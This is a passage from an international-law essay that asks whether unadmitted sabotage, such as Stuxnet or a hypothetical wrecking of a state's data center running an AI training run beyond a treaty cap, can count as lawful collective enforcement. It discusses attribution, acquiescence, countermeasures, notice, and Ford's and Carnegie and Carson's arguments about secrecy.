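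The International Law Commission has a stricter rule for a related question, when an organization must answer for conduct that wasn't originally its own. Under Article 9 of its 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organizations, the organization must have acknowledged the conduct and adopted it as its own. The Commission had already written a similar rule for states, drawing on the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice held that the militants who took the embassy were not at first acting for Iran, but that the occupation became Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved it and decided to continue it. In its commentary, the Commission distinguishes adoption from mere support or endorsement, so a resolution that thanked a saboteur, or made use of the delay he had caused, would probably not count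 as adoption.

Nothing in the rule obviously prevents a council from adopting sabotage without knowing who did it. The council in State B's agreement might declare that the wrecking of the data center was the agreement's response to B's breach, without naming the saboteur. But it would have to know that somebody wrecked the center deliberately. In Stuxnet's first two years there was no publicly known act for anyone to adopt. The council would also be accepting responsibility for an operation whose motives and side effects it might not know. If a night guard had died in the fire, the members would have accepted responsibility for that death too. Adoption mainly establishes whom the victim can hold responsible, and it doesn't make an unlawful act lawful.

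### Silence as consent

When governments say nothing about an act, its defenders may argue that those governments have accepted it. International law sometimes treats silence as acceptance, which is called acquiescence. Kopela's *The Legal Value of Silence as State Conduct in the Jurisprudence of International Tribunals* quotes a definition of acquiescence as the absence of protest in circumstances that generally call for one. *State Silence as Acceptance* (2024), an article in the British Yearbook of International Law, defines silence as inaction against the background of another state's claim, so a state isn't silent in this sense until another state has made a claim.

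Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019), in *Quantum of Silence*, examined how scholars use silence in arguments about when states may go to war. They found that scholars usually cite it to support broad claims to use force, and concluded that no amount of silence has a clear legal effect. One reason is that governments often don't know what they are supposed to have accepted. A state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council, but apparently not every other state learns of these reports at the time. Lewis and colleagues observe that states cannot choose whether to speak out about positions they have never heard of. This problem is much worse with operations that governments deny.

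The international lawyer Danae Azaria told legal advisers at the Council of Europe in March 2026 that the clearer and more consistent a state's claim is, the more reasonable it is to assume that other states know of it, and the sooner their silence may count as acceptance. When a claim is vague, other states have less reason to react, and they must stay silent for longer before anyone can infer much from it.

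The hardest case is an operation that nearly everyone attributes to the same state. Stuxnet and its reported makers have been publicly known for years, so ignorance doesn't fully explain a government's silence. Lewis and colleagues also count as silence a failure to respond to conduct that reflects a legal position, even an unstated one. But Stuxnet could reflect several positions. Its makers may have thought they were enforcing the Council's orders, or defending themselves against a future attack, or that breaking machines with code was lawful anyway. They may also have had no legal position and simply not expected to be caught. A government that kept quiet cannot have accepted all of these, and there is no way to tell which one it accepted.

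Some defenders argue that the Council as a whole might authorize an act by staying silent about it. Chayes compared this silence with abstention. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but by long practice a permanent member can abstain and let a resolution pass. Lobel and Ratner reject the comparison because a member that abstains presumably accepts that the measure will go through, whereas the Council may fail to condemn an act only because it is deadlocked. They add that the Council has a duty to decide about breaches of the peace, and that treating its silence as permission would encourage it to avoid deciding.

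People can stretch this kind of inference very far. In June 1981 Israel openly bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq, and the Council unanimously passed Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the attack. D'Amato nevertheless argued that the resolution could only be seen as covert support for Israel. By that reasoning, almost any response by the Council could count as approval.

### Duties owed to every member

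A state might not need the collective's approval if it has its own right to respond. Ordinarily, only a state injured by a breach can take countermeasures. But some duties protect an interest that a whole group shares. If State B secretly trains a dangerous AI model, it might not injure any one member more than the rest, and the same is true of a state that secretly enriches uranium.

Article 48 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility allows any member of a group of states to hold an offender responsible for breaching a duty that protects the group's collective interest. That member can demand that the offender stop the breach and make amends to those it harmed. The Commission's examples include a treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of a region. Members of the Commission could not agree on whether a state in this position may also take countermeasures,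 and they thought state practice was too sparse to settle the question. In Article 54 they wrote that nothing in their rules prevented such a state from taking "lawful measures", but they did not specify which measures were lawful.

Governments have since disagreed, largely in statements about cyber operations. In 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, said that states not directly injured could take countermeasures to support a state that was. France rejected such collective countermeasures that year. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was open to them in limited circumstances, while Canada said in 2022 that it did not yet see enough state practice to conclude that the law allowed them. Costa Rica and Ireland published more favourable views in 2023. Outside the cyber field, Western governments froze Russia's central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and some lawyers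 defend the freeze as a collective countermeasure.

Even if Estonia's view prevails, it won't help a saboteur much. The ban on forcible countermeasures rules out blowing up a data center and, many lawyers think, destroying its machines with code. A state taking countermeasures must also first call on the offender to comply. The governments that froze the Russian reserves announced what they were doing and why.

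Acting for a shared interest is also different from acting as the group. Article 48 gives each member its own standing to complain. One member can use it without any decision by the others, and two members could use it to make opposite demands. Kelsen might still count the complaining state as the community's organ, but it would not be one under the institutional definition.

### A secret mandate

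Implied authority, later approval and acquiescence all require other states to identify both an act and a claim that somebody makes for it, even if the claim comes from a council that adopts the act as its own. A mandate given in advance doesn't depend on this, because the decision comes before the act. A council might therefore authorize sabotage and tell nobody.

Suppose that State B's agreement has sixty members and a council of fifteen. The council meets behind closed doors, accepts the inspectors' report, votes to let one of its members wreck the data center, and keeps a sealed record. The operation succeeds, and the forty-five members outside the council know no more about it than B does. Does the sabotage count as the regime's act?

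In White's terms it probably has. The competent body decided under its voting rules, and a corporate will doesn't depend on every member knowing about the decision. Closed meetings are not improper in themselves. The Security Council can meet in private and always does so to choose its candidate for Secretary-General. Unlike Kelsen's secret society, this council has some legal power to act.

The council's power comes from the treaty, so it matters what the members agreed to. If the treaty lets the council order "measures" against a violator, most members probably had trade restrictions in mind, and they might reasonably say that they never gave fifteen states permission to destroy property in secret. If the treaty says that the council may authorize covert operations and keep them sealed for, say, five years, the members have accepted in advance that they won't know about each one. Many countries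 handle sealed search warrants this way. The public knows that judges can issue them but not whose house the police are about to search, and a court can examine the warrants later. Under such a treaty, the sabotage would be the act of all sixty members in a fairly full sense.

Secrecy would still remove a check that the other members usually have. White notes that most of the Security Council's decisions depend on states to carry them out, for instance by refusing to trade with the offender. If many states think the Council has exceeded its powers, they can be slow to comply, which he regards as a rudimentary form of accountability. Sabotage needs only one willing state, so the forty-five members outside the room have no task they could refuse to perform.

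The members who agreed to a sealed mandate could also disagree about what they had decided. During the Iraq dispute of 1998, a State Department spokesman called the final wording of Resolution 1154 less relevant than the private discussions around it. Other governments could at least cite the published text in reply. With a sealed mandate, only the fifteen members could say whether the saboteur was supposed to stop one training run or destroy the whole site, and they could not complain in public without revealing the mandate.

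A secret mandate is also hardest to get when a regime's frustrated members would most want one. B's ally has a veto on the council and would attend the meeting, so it could block the vote or warn B. If the other members met without it, they would be acting as a group of states with a common plan, not as the council. A blocked council might instead refer the matter to the full membership. In 1950 the UN General Assembly gave itself the power, in a resolution called Uniting for Peace, to recommend collective action when a veto paralyses the Security Council, and Pellet thinks NATO's members should have used it over Kosovo. A vote by all sixty members would give sabotage a far better claim to be the collective's act than a vote by fifteen, but B is one of the sixty and would learn of the plan.

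## What secrecy removes: notice, reasons and review

When a court freezes a company's bank account, it sends the company an order that names the debt and the judge, explains how to appeal, and states what the company must pay to get its money back. Even if the company disagrees with the judge, it knows what to do next. If State B's treaty allows sealed mandates, sabotage can be the collective act of all sixty members even though B receives nothing like this order. Under international law, a state that carries out enforcement itself must give the target a rough equivalent of the order. Governments disagree about how much of it they may leave out when they act in secret.

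### Demand, notice and an offer to talk

The International Law Commission (2001) drafted the conditions for countermeasures that appear in the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Under Article 52, an injured state must call on the offender to meet its obligations, notify it of the decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. If the state needs "urgent countermeasures" to preserve its rights, it may skip the notice and the offer, but not the initial demand. Deeks, in *Defend Forward and Cyber Countermeasures*, repeats the commission's example of a state that freezes the offender's assets before the offender can withdraw them.

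The requirement to make that demand is old. In 1914 German troops destroyed Portuguese posts in Angola after the garrison at Naulilaa had killed three Germans. An arbitral tribunal held in 1928 that a reprisal is unlawful unless the injured state has first demanded redress without success. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, traces the rule from that award to the International Court of Justice's 1997 judgment about a dam project on the Danube. James Crawford, the commission's last special rapporteur on the subject, thought the demand followed from the purpose of countermeasures, because a state may not realize that it is breaking a rule and might stop if told. His predecessor, Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, found in 1992 that states had made a demand first in the overwhelming majority of recorded incidents, including urgent ones. The exceptions, such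 as some asset freezes, came during open disputes in which each side already knew the other's complaint.

This requirement is easy to meet. According to Dias, the demand needs no special form, and a state can rely on a general condemnation or on a collective protest such as a UN resolution. Anyone acting against State B could therefore point to the inspectors' report and the council's debates, although the council never passed a resolution. B would know what the others objected to. But it wouldn't know that anyone had decided to act on the objection or what would satisfy them, and notice is supposed to provide that information.

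The purpose of a countermeasure also limits it. Article 49 allows countermeasures "only" to induce the offender to comply, so the injured state must end them once the offender complies, and should choose reversible ones where it can. *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures* (Roscini, 2014) quotes the commission's warning that irreparable damage could amount to punishment. Dias reads Article 50's ban on force as excluding even minor uses of it.

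A saboteur might reply that the target doesn't need to understand anything, because code that stops the centrifuges also stops the breach. Lawyers disagree about whether this counts as inducing compliance, since "inducing" suggests influencing the offender's will. Dias argues that it can also mean securing compliance directly, as when a state disables the computers from which another state is attacking it. By that reading, sabotage that ended B's training run could serve a countermeasure's purpose even if B blamed faulty chips. But an offender may also owe compensation or a promise not to repeat the breach, and the injured state can't obtain either through sabotage if the offender doesn't know that anyone is demanding it.

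### The argument for acting without warning

Several governments think these procedures make little sense for cyber operations. In a 2018 speech, Britain's Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, denied that states must always give prior notice and argued that the law should not make a state expose highly sensitive capabilities. Malicious code often works only because the target doesn't know about a flaw in its own software, so a warning may let the target fix it. A hostile operation can also end before diplomats have drafted a notice. Deeks adds that public warnings have had limited effect on Russia and China.

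Israel's deputy attorney general, Roy Schöndorf, set out its views in 2020. Dias lists Israel, France, the Netherlands and several Nordic countries among the states that waive prior notice in urgent cases. Objections to a strict duty to notify and negotiate first are older than the cyber debate. Britain, the United States, Germany, Japan and Ireland all raised them while the commission was drafting its articles, and Israel did so in 1999. Some of these states worried that an offender could use negotiations to stall. Dias concludes that it is unclear whether this part of Article 52 fully reflects customary law, the unwritten law that comes from what states do and accept as binding.

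The United States, Britain, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica go further and would waive even the initial demand in exceptional cases. The Czech Republic, however, holds that the requirement to make this demand applies online as it does elsewhere. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a nonbinding study by experts convened by a NATO-affiliated center, requires notice except where it would make the countermeasure pointless. Deeks thinks this exception could become the norm.

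These governments concede that countermeasures exist to restore compliance and must be proportionate and non-forcible. They also accept that a state that blames the wrong country is responsible for the mistake.

The reasons for skipping a warning are weaker grounds for staying silent afterwards. The arguments from speed and surprise no longer apply once the operation is over. Wright's argument about capabilities still has some force, because an admission may help the target work out how the intruder got in, and the intruder may want to use the same route again. But a state can usually admit that it acted without explaining how. None of the government statements that Dias and Deeks discuss claims a right to permanent silence. Britain and France hold that a state has no duty to say publicly who was responsible for a hostile cyber operation or to publish its evidence. But declining to prove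 the original accusation in public is different from hiding their own response to it.

Dias would allow a state to skip prior notice where notice would defeat the purpose, provided that the two sides can still settle the dispute peacefully. Dias suggests that the state can give notice and offer to negotiate after it acts. A state that never acknowledges its operation would have trouble meeting the condition of peaceful settlement, since two governments can't negotiate an end to something that one of them denies doing.

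Deeks is more sympathetic to covert action, but she too thinks the target has to learn that the act was a countermeasure. She imagines that Russian military intelligence corrupts the voter rolls of twenty counties in North Carolina, so that twenty thousand people cannot vote. The United States responds without warning by disabling a server that carries the Russian Foreign Ministry's communications. An American official has already said in a speech that the country will answer election interference with countermeasures, and Washington tells Moscow soon after the operation that it was a countermeasure. Without such messages, Russia could take the operation for a new violation and retaliate.

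The argument from urgency is also weaker for treaty enforcement than for hacking. A training run lasts months, and B's council had time to meet twice. The reported cyber campaign against Iran began in 2006 and lasted for years. Surprise may still be necessary in such cases, but that justifies secrecy only until the operation has worked.

### Was Stuxnet a lawful countermeasure?

Roscini tested this defence against the law as it stood in November 2013, assuming that states were behind the virus. He first asked whether Iran had broken any obligation. He doubted that it had breached the NPT's ban on manufacturing nuclear weapons, because "manufacture" may cover only designing and building warheads, and he saw no evidence that Iran had done this. Iran's failures under its safeguards agreement may have breached that agreement without breaching the NPT, because on one reading the NPT only obliges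 states to sign such an agreement. But he thought it beyond dispute that Iran had defied the Security Council's orders to stop enriching uranium, so there was at least one breach to respond to.

The defence also requires that the state taking countermeasures was itself injured. Every NPT member has an interest in the others' compliance, but a member is legally injured only if the breach specially affects it or radically changes every member's position under the same obligation. Roscini argues that an Iranian bomb would not change the position of the United States under the ban on acquiring bombs, because the treaty exempts the recognized nuclear powers from that ban. Israel had never joined the treaty. If the safeguards agreement is a bilateral contract, the injured party is the IAEA. Roscini finds no state that was specially affected by Iran's defiance of the Security Council. He also sees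 a strong argument that uninjured states lose any right they may have to take countermeasures once the Council has imposed mandatory sanctions.

Some of this is open to challenge. The International Law Commission listed disarmament treaties among those whose breach can injure every party, and an Israeli lawyer would surely argue that Iran's enrichment program specially affects Israel. Roscini also writes that the IAEA had not established Iran's noncompliance, which is hard to reconcile with the Board's formal finding of noncompliance in September 2005.

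Roscini finds that nobody made the required demand or gave notice. Dias's looser standard would help Stuxnet's makers, because the Council's resolutions could serve as the demand. But Roscini calls a duty to announce cyber countermeasures "probably unrealistic". He notes that a state need not specify what it will do or when, so it could give a general warning and keep the operation secret.

Stuxnet is easier to defend on proportionality, which depends partly on whether a measure affects third states. The code did little on computers that lacked the Siemens software Natanz used, and each infected computer could pass it to no more than three others. Reversibility is more doubtful, because the damage to the centrifuges was permanent. Roscini would generally prefer an attack that only floods a system with traffic, but that was unlikely to work against a plant with no connection to the internet.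 The duty to choose reversible measures also isn't absolute.

The ban on force is the clearest reason to reject the defence. Roscini holds that if Stuxnet physically damaged the centrifuges, it was a use of force and could not be a countermeasure. He states this conditionally because it was still unclear how many of the failures at Natanz the virus caused. Several Council members also said in debates that the resolutions on Iran did not permit force.

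Only the lack of notice has much to do with secrecy. If the two governments had announced Stuxnet on the day it struck, it would still have been forcible, and according to Roscini neither government would have been an injured state. Secrecy meant that no government had to defend the operation or give Iran an argument to answer, but it did not make the operation unlawful.

### Force that nobody reports

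A state that uses force without the Security Council's permission can usually justify it only as self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and requires the state to report its measures to the Council immediately. The right lasts until the Council has taken the steps needed to restore peace, so the report gives the Council a chance to take over. Roscini thinks a claim of self-defence would have failed for Stuxnet in any case, because building nuclear weapons is not an armed attack, and enriching uranium is even further from being one.

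The leading judgment on unreported force is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). In early 1984 the CIA arranged the mining of Nicaraguan harbors. Edgar Chamorro, then a leader of the US-backed rebels, testified that the CIA handed him a press release in which the rebels claimed responsibility for the mining. Early in the case the United States maintained that it was helping El Salvador and other neighbors defend themselves against Nicaragua, but it had not reported this to the Security Council.

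The International Court of Justice rejected this plea by twelve votes to three, but not because of the missing report. The judges had decided, by eleven votes to four, that an American reservation kept them from applying multilateral treaties such as the Charter. They applied customary law instead and found that it imposed no duty to report. But they held that the absence of a report may be one sign that a state did not believe it was acting in self-defence. They recalled that the United States had made the same argument against the Soviet Union over Afghanistan. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, dissented. He regarded the report as procedural and did not think a state could forfeit its right to self-defence by omitting it.

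The inference from silence seems weak for covert operations, because a government may sincerely believe that it is defending itself and still hide the fact, perhaps to avoid a wider war. The judgment bears more directly on sabotage where the judges declined to attribute to states legal views that they had not put forward themselves. The United States had pleaded self-defence, so the court examined self-defence and did not construct a bolder theory of intervention on its behalf. When no state admits to an act of sabotage, a court has no plea to examine.

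Secret operations also do little to change the law. In its 2018 conclusions on customary law, the International Law Commission said that a practice can help form a rule only if other states know about it, even if the public doesn't, and that it was hard to see how confidential conduct could count before somebody revealed it. The American lawyer David Fidler read the muted reaction to Stuxnet as a sign that governments don't regard such operations as force. Roscini disagrees because no state had admitted or justified the act. Iran's foreign minister denounced "nuclear terrorism" before the UN in September 2012, so the reaction was not entirely silent either. Governments that want a right to covert countermeasures therefore have to argue for it openly, as Wright did.

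### Public rules, secret execution

Philosophers of law have given more general reasons for publicity. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller described a king, Rex, who drafts a code and promises to decide every case by it, but keeps it a state secret. His subjects are furious because they can't know which rules he will judge them by. Fuller admitted that few people read the laws that govern them, but he still wanted governments to publish those laws, partly because nobody can otherwise check whether officials are following them. He also held that officials' actions must match the rules they have declared.

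The cap on computing power in State B's agreement is public, so B can't complain that it was judged by a secret rule of conduct. The rule on penalties is more of a problem. If the treaty mentions only trade restrictions and B loses a data center to sabotage, the penalty doesn't match the declared rule, even if B knew it was cheating.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test of publicity: an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not survive being made public. One of his examples is whether weak states may jointly attack a neighbor that has grown alarmingly strong but has done no harm. Kant concluded that this principle is unjust, because a state that announced it would bring on the attack it feared by prompting the strong neighbor to strike first.

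Preventive sabotage against a rival's weapons program looks uncomfortably like that example, but sixty governments could publicly sign a treaty stating that "a state that secretly breaks this agreement may lose the machines it used to break it." That principle seems to pass Kant's test. Kant warned, however, that passing the test does not prove a principle just, since a state that is strong enough has no need to hide its intentions.

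A defender of covert enforcement can build on this by arguing that a rule may be public while its execution stays secret, as with sealed search warrants. Police forces announce that they use unmarked cars to catch speeding drivers, but they aren't expected to publish where the cars will be. Kant's test applies to the principle, not to the details of carrying it out, and Fuller's king would have had few critics if he had published his code and kept only his patrols secret.

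This is a good answer to the claim that all secrecy in enforcement is lawless, but it doesn't extend to unadmitted sabotage. The officer in the unmarked car eventually pulls the driver over, shows a badge and writes a ticket that the driver can contest, so the secrecy ends by the time the driver is penalized. If the police kept their role secret throughout and slashed speeders' tires overnight, drivers would have to guess whether they had been speeding, and nobody could check whether the police slashed only speeders' tires.

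### Who has to be told

A state that sabotages B's data center can also choose whom to tell. B, the inspection agency, the other members and the general public would each use the information differently.

Whether sabotage meets the condition that somebody communicates the harm as a response to the breach depends mainly on what the target, B, is told. B has to learn that the damage was deliberate, which breach prompted it, and what would end or prevent more of it. A private message is enough, and B's leaders may find it easier to back down if their public doesn't know. B may not need to know who the saboteur is if the message comes through someone who can vouch for the terms, such as the chair of the treaty's council.

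The inspection agency matters more for limits. If the harm is supposed to last until B is back under the cap, someone has to confirm when that happens, which is the agency's job. The agency also has to be able to tell wreckage from concealment. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert, which it didn't publicly admit until 2018. The United States gave the IAEA its evidence that the building was a reactor only in April 2008, by which time Syria had cleared the site and built something else there, so the inspectors had to work with what was left.

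Still, an agency whose job is to inspect B isn't necessarily the right body to judge the saboteur. The condition of reviewable limits requires a reviewer who can take B's complaint and see the file. A small panel sitting in private might meet that condition. The Ombudsperson for the UN's Al Qaeda sanctions list already reviews cases that rest partly on confidential information from governments. But a panel can't hear B's complaint unless the saboteur, or the council that authorized the operation, has acknowledged it to the panel.

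The other members have a stronger claim to know if the sabotage is supposed to be their act or, as Feinberg would want, to express disapproval in their name. But they could learn that the regime had responded without learning who did it or how. Communication and review don't strictly require the public to know. Public knowledge may deter other governments, and it lets voters judge what their own government has done, but it also makes it harder for B to retreat quietly.

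A state could therefore preserve both communication and review by informing only the target and a reviewer, and it could still decline to comment to journalists. Ordinary deniable sabotage does not meet even this minimum, because its sponsor admits nothing to anyone outside the operation.

### State B with and without a note

Suppose State A decides to use code to stop State B's training run. Suppose too that the code breaks nothing, so that we can set aside the ban on force. It makes the software that divides work among B's chips fail every few hours, and A can switch the code off at any time.

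On the morning the failures begin, A sends B a note. In it, A cites the inspectors' report, admits responsibility for the code, and promises to switch it off within a day of the inspectors confirming that the run has ended. A also offers to meet and agrees to accept a tribunal's binding decision on whether the run exceeded the cap.

B can now make the failures stop by ending the run and letting the inspectors in. If B thinks the inspectors mistook a weather simulation for AI training, it can show its logs to the tribunal. If B is right, A is responsible for an unlawful act and owes compensation. B can also end the run and still contest the finding. Article 52 requires a state to suspend its countermeasures once the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can make binding decisions. If A leaves the code running after that, B can publish the note and show that A has broken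 its word.

Once B receives the note, its engineers will stop looking for bugs and start looking for A's code, which they may find within a week. B might also copy the half-trained model to another site or retaliate against A. A government that cares only about stopping this one run could therefore reasonably prefer to say nothing.

Without the note, the same code causes the same failures, and B's engineers blame the chips, then the software, then each other. Eventually somebody in the cabinet correctly guesses that a foreign state is punishing B for breaking the cap. It's a reasonable guess a few weeks after two angry council meetings. But B still doesn't know whether the saboteur would be satisfied if B shrank the run to the permitted size, or wants the whole data center closed.

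B tries the smaller run. The failures continue, perhaps because A hasn't noticed the change, and B's cabinet concludes that obeying the cap gains it nothing. If the failures had stopped, B could not have told whether the cause was its compliance or the latest software update. A can't tell it without admitting the operation, and the inspectors don't know. If the inspectors were wrong about the run from the start, B can show them its logs, but they have no power to call off an operation they know nothing about. On its own, B can harden its systems and hide the next run better.

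In the original case, the data center is already wrecked, so no note could help B prevent that harm. But B could still learn from a later note whether rebuilding the center would lead to a second attack.

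## The case for treating unadmitted sabotage as enforcement of the treaty

Officials who run covert operations can't defend them in public, so the defence tends to come from people outside government. Christopher Ford, an American nonproliferation official who was out of office at the time, offered one in a talk in late 2011. By then newspapers had reported on Stuxnet and the killing of several nuclear scientists. They had also reported that the CIA had slipped Iran a faulty bomb design and that somebody had put defective parts into Iran's supply chain. In *Nonproliferation and Covert War*, Ford thought the usual objections to such a campaign were weaker than most commentators supposed, though he did not claim to know how much of the reporting was true or who was responsible.

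### The price of a breach

Ford called Iran's program a "systemic crisis" for the whole nonproliferation regime, not just a problem about Iran, because the international community was plainly failing to enforce the NPT's rules. If Iran built a bomb and prospered, the next government that considered cheating would have a successful example to follow.

Critics said that sabotage would never stop the Iranian program. Ford agreed that it probably wouldn't, but said that delay is worth having if a government has a plan for using the time. He also suggested that Washington might have reason to continue a covert struggle after Iran had a bomb, to demonstrate "the price that any country may have to pay" for violating the treaty. He compared this to the 1757 execution of the British admiral John Byng, which prompted Voltaire's joke that the British shot an admiral now and then to encourage the others.

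On this view, sabotage protects an interest that all the treaty's members share. A country that could build a bomb but has chosen not to relies on others to make the same choice, so it benefits when cheating goes badly for the cheater, even if it would never say so in public.

### If open strikes are lawful

Ford also answered the objection that covert war is illegal. American law defines covert action by its hidden sponsor, so a government may do in secret what it could lawfully have done in the open. The United States and Israel maintained that open strikes on Iran were "on the table", and Ford presumed they thought such strikes would be lawful self-defence. If so, he argued, the "lesser-included" category of a covert campaign should be lawful too. A computer worm is likely to kill fewer people than an air raid, and because its sponsor can deny it, the target may have fewer ways to retaliate.

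This is fairly strong as a point about war, since armies lay ambushes and nobody expects a soldier to announce himself before he fires. But permission to do a greater harm doesn't always cover a smaller one. A court may send a man to prison for ten years, but it may not have him beaten in an alley, even if he would prefer the beating. If an open strike is lawful partly because the state justifies it publicly and reports it to the Security Council, an unadmitted strike lacks part of what made the open one lawful. Ford could reply that the International Court of Justice found no duty to report in customary law.

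It is more doubtful that open strikes would have been lawful. Ford argued that the old requirement that an attack be imminent should be relaxed for nuclear weapons, and he suggested that past strikes, including Israel's raids on reactors in Iraq and Syria, might amount to an emerging rule of customary law. But the Security Council had unanimously condemned the raid on Iraq.

Even if Ford is right about self-defence, that would not make sabotage a form of treaty enforcement. Israel could claim self-defence against a hostile neighbour that had never signed the NPT and so had not broken it. Self-defence would be much harder to claim against Romania, even though the IAEA reported Romania's noncompliance. Ford's legal argument depends on a threat, and his argument about the regime depends on a breach. He thinks Iran both posed a threat and breached the treaty, so it's easy to miss that the arguments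 are separate.

### Keeping breaches quiet

Other research suggests that secrecy itself can protect a rule. Scholars of treaties usually assume that exposing a breach helps, because other members can punish the cheat and trust that they will hear about the next one. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), agree that this is often true but describe two ways exposure can backfire. In what they call the pessimism mechanism, a government that learns how many others are cheating expects less disgrace if it cheats too. In the threat mechanism, a government that learns of a rival's secret weapons may break the rule to protect itself.

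Their formal model has a violator, an onlooker, and an enforcer that knows about the breach when the onlooker does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the rule is worth 5 to the onlooker, while having a bomb is worth 3, plus another 4 if its rival is armed. The onlooker keeps the rule if it knows that its rival has kept it, because 5 is more than 3, and arms if it knows that its rival has armed, because 3 + 4 is more than 5. If it is unsure and puts the chance that its rival has cheated at *x*, keeping the rule is better on average by 2(1 − *x*) − 2*x*, which is positive when *x* is below one half.

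So an enforcer that can't make the violator back down may still keep the onlooker in the treaty by saying nothing about the breach. Carnegie and Carson expect the enforcer to publish what it knows if it can reverse the breach, or if the onlooker would keep the rule anyway.

They checked this against thirteen cases of secret nuclear programs, using declassified American documents. American officials hid what they knew in five of them: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. In each case the officials doubted they could stop the program and feared that other states would follow. In July 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote of Israel's arsenal that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September, Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep it secret.

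Washington exposed South Korea's nuclear program, through authorized leaks and quiet talks with suppliers, because it expected Seoul to give way. Seoul suspended the program in December 1976. American officials did not expect Brazil to give way, but they publicized its program because they saw little risk that others would copy it.

The documents are good evidence of what American officials believed, but they can't show whether the officials were right. Nobody knows how many states would have armed if Nixon had announced Israel's bomb in 1969, and *The New York Times* reported on it the next year anyway. Carnegie and Carson also argue that, in the long term, members who realize the best-informed state sometimes hides breaches may suspect cheating where there is none.

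Carnegie and Carson write about governments that hide breaches, not governments that hide punishments, so a defender of sabotage has to extend their argument, though the extension is fairly natural. Punishing a state openly reveals its offence. Suppose one government discovers State B's oversized training run before anyone else does and secretly ruins it with code. The other members still believe that everyone respects the cap, and B doesn't get its model. The enforcer in Carnegie and Carson's model doesn't have this option, because it can only publicize a breach and try to reverse it, or hide the breach and accept it.

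This defence only works while the breach is secret. Newspapers had discussed Iran's enrichment program for years before anyone found Stuxnet, and in the original case the council debated State B's training run twice. The defence also conflicts with Ford's, because he wanted future violators to see what happens to cheats, while the officials in Carnegie and Carson's documents were trying to keep other governments from learning that anyone had cheated. A defender can use either argument for a given operation, but probably not both.

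However, a collective body could find a breach without publishing the finding. Governments often have proof of cheating that they won't release, because releasing it would show how they got it. *Secrets in Global Governance*, a 2018 draft chapter by Carnegie and Carson, gives the example of Pakistan in 1978. The United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about its weapons program and knew that publicity would help other states to act, but kept the evidence to itself. Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international organization should sometimes work like a bank vault, where governments can deposit such evidence safely.

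Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, report that when the IAEA got better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The agency also gained broader inspection powers in the 1990s, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to better secrecy. In any case, the finding supports secrecy inside an agency that the members set up together, whereas a state that commits sabotage alone keeps both the evidence and the decision to itself.

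### The argument in steps

Ford doesn't set out a formal argument that sabotage enforces the treaty, but a defender could build one from his concern for the regime:

1. The treaty's rule protects all the members, so stopping a breach benefits all of them.
2. A collective body has found that the accused state broke the rule.
3. The bodies that should respond are blocked.
4. The sabotage stops what the rule forbids.
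5. The sabotage therefore enforces the rule for all the members.

Suppose several villages share a lake and ban fishing during the spawning season. Their wardens catch a man breaking the ban, but his cousin blocks the vote to take away his nets. One night somebody cuts the nets. The fish spawn, every village eats better the next year, and the man has lost only what he used to break the rule. Saying that nobody had enforced the ban would seem pedantic.

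The wrecking of State B's data center fits these steps almost exactly. The argument also has an advantage over the theory of implied authorization, because it doesn't require reading a permission into a resolution that several governments thought they had worded to exclude it.

### Who found the breach

In real operations, governments seldom wait for the collective body's verdict before reaching their own. According to Ford, Washington began openly calling Iran's nuclear work a violation of the NPT in 2004, the year before the IAEA's Board made its formal finding. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor without waiting for the inspectors.

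The political scientist Doreen Horschig, in *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, notes that governments can justify such attacks on suspicion alone, even when the target is under safeguards. She quotes Sigvard Eklund, director general of the IAEA when Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, who concluded that "it is the Agency's safeguards regime which has been attacked".

Stuxnet fits this step better, because the reported campaign began in 2006, after the Board's finding. But a finding about a state's undeclared nuclear work doesn't cover every response to it. It doesn't cover the killing of Iranian physicists by gunmen and bombers in those years, for example, because the NPT binds states and the Board made no finding against any physicist.

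### Who may enforce the rule

Israel, which reportedly helped build Stuxnet, has never joined the NPT. A defender may answer that sabotage by a state outside the treaty can serve the treaty's purpose just as well. Israel could also say that it was upholding the Security Council's orders to Iran, and that as a UN member it has an interest in those orders being followed.

But the NPT's members without nuclear weapons give up the bomb and accept inspections partly because others do the same. Israel has refused to sign the treaty and has nuclear weapons, so it would be enforcing against Iran a rule that it doesn't accept for itself. The United States, its reported partner in Stuxnet, had agreed to help hide Israel's arsenal. The sabotage would still serve the treaty's goal of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but other members would be reluctant to say that Israel had acted for them.

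### Whether the regime was blocked

When State B's ally vetoes trade restrictions, B faces none under the agreement's voting rule. The members accepted that rule when they signed, and some might not have joined without a veto. A defender can object that the ally was protecting a friend and never considered the evidence. That may be a fair complaint, but people who lose a vote often complain about the other side's motives. If such a complaint entitled them to act anyway, the veto would have little effect.

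The Security Council wasn't blocked in the case of Stuxnet, since it kept adding to its sanctions on Iran while the reported campaign was under way. Ford could reply that the sanctions weren't working. Horschig agrees that sanctions have not been effective at stopping active weapons programs, though they have deterred some states from starting them. But if that reply is enough, the argument's third step has to be that the regime's bodies *have not succeeded yet*, a condition that any impatient government could satisfy.

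### Whether the harm restores compliance

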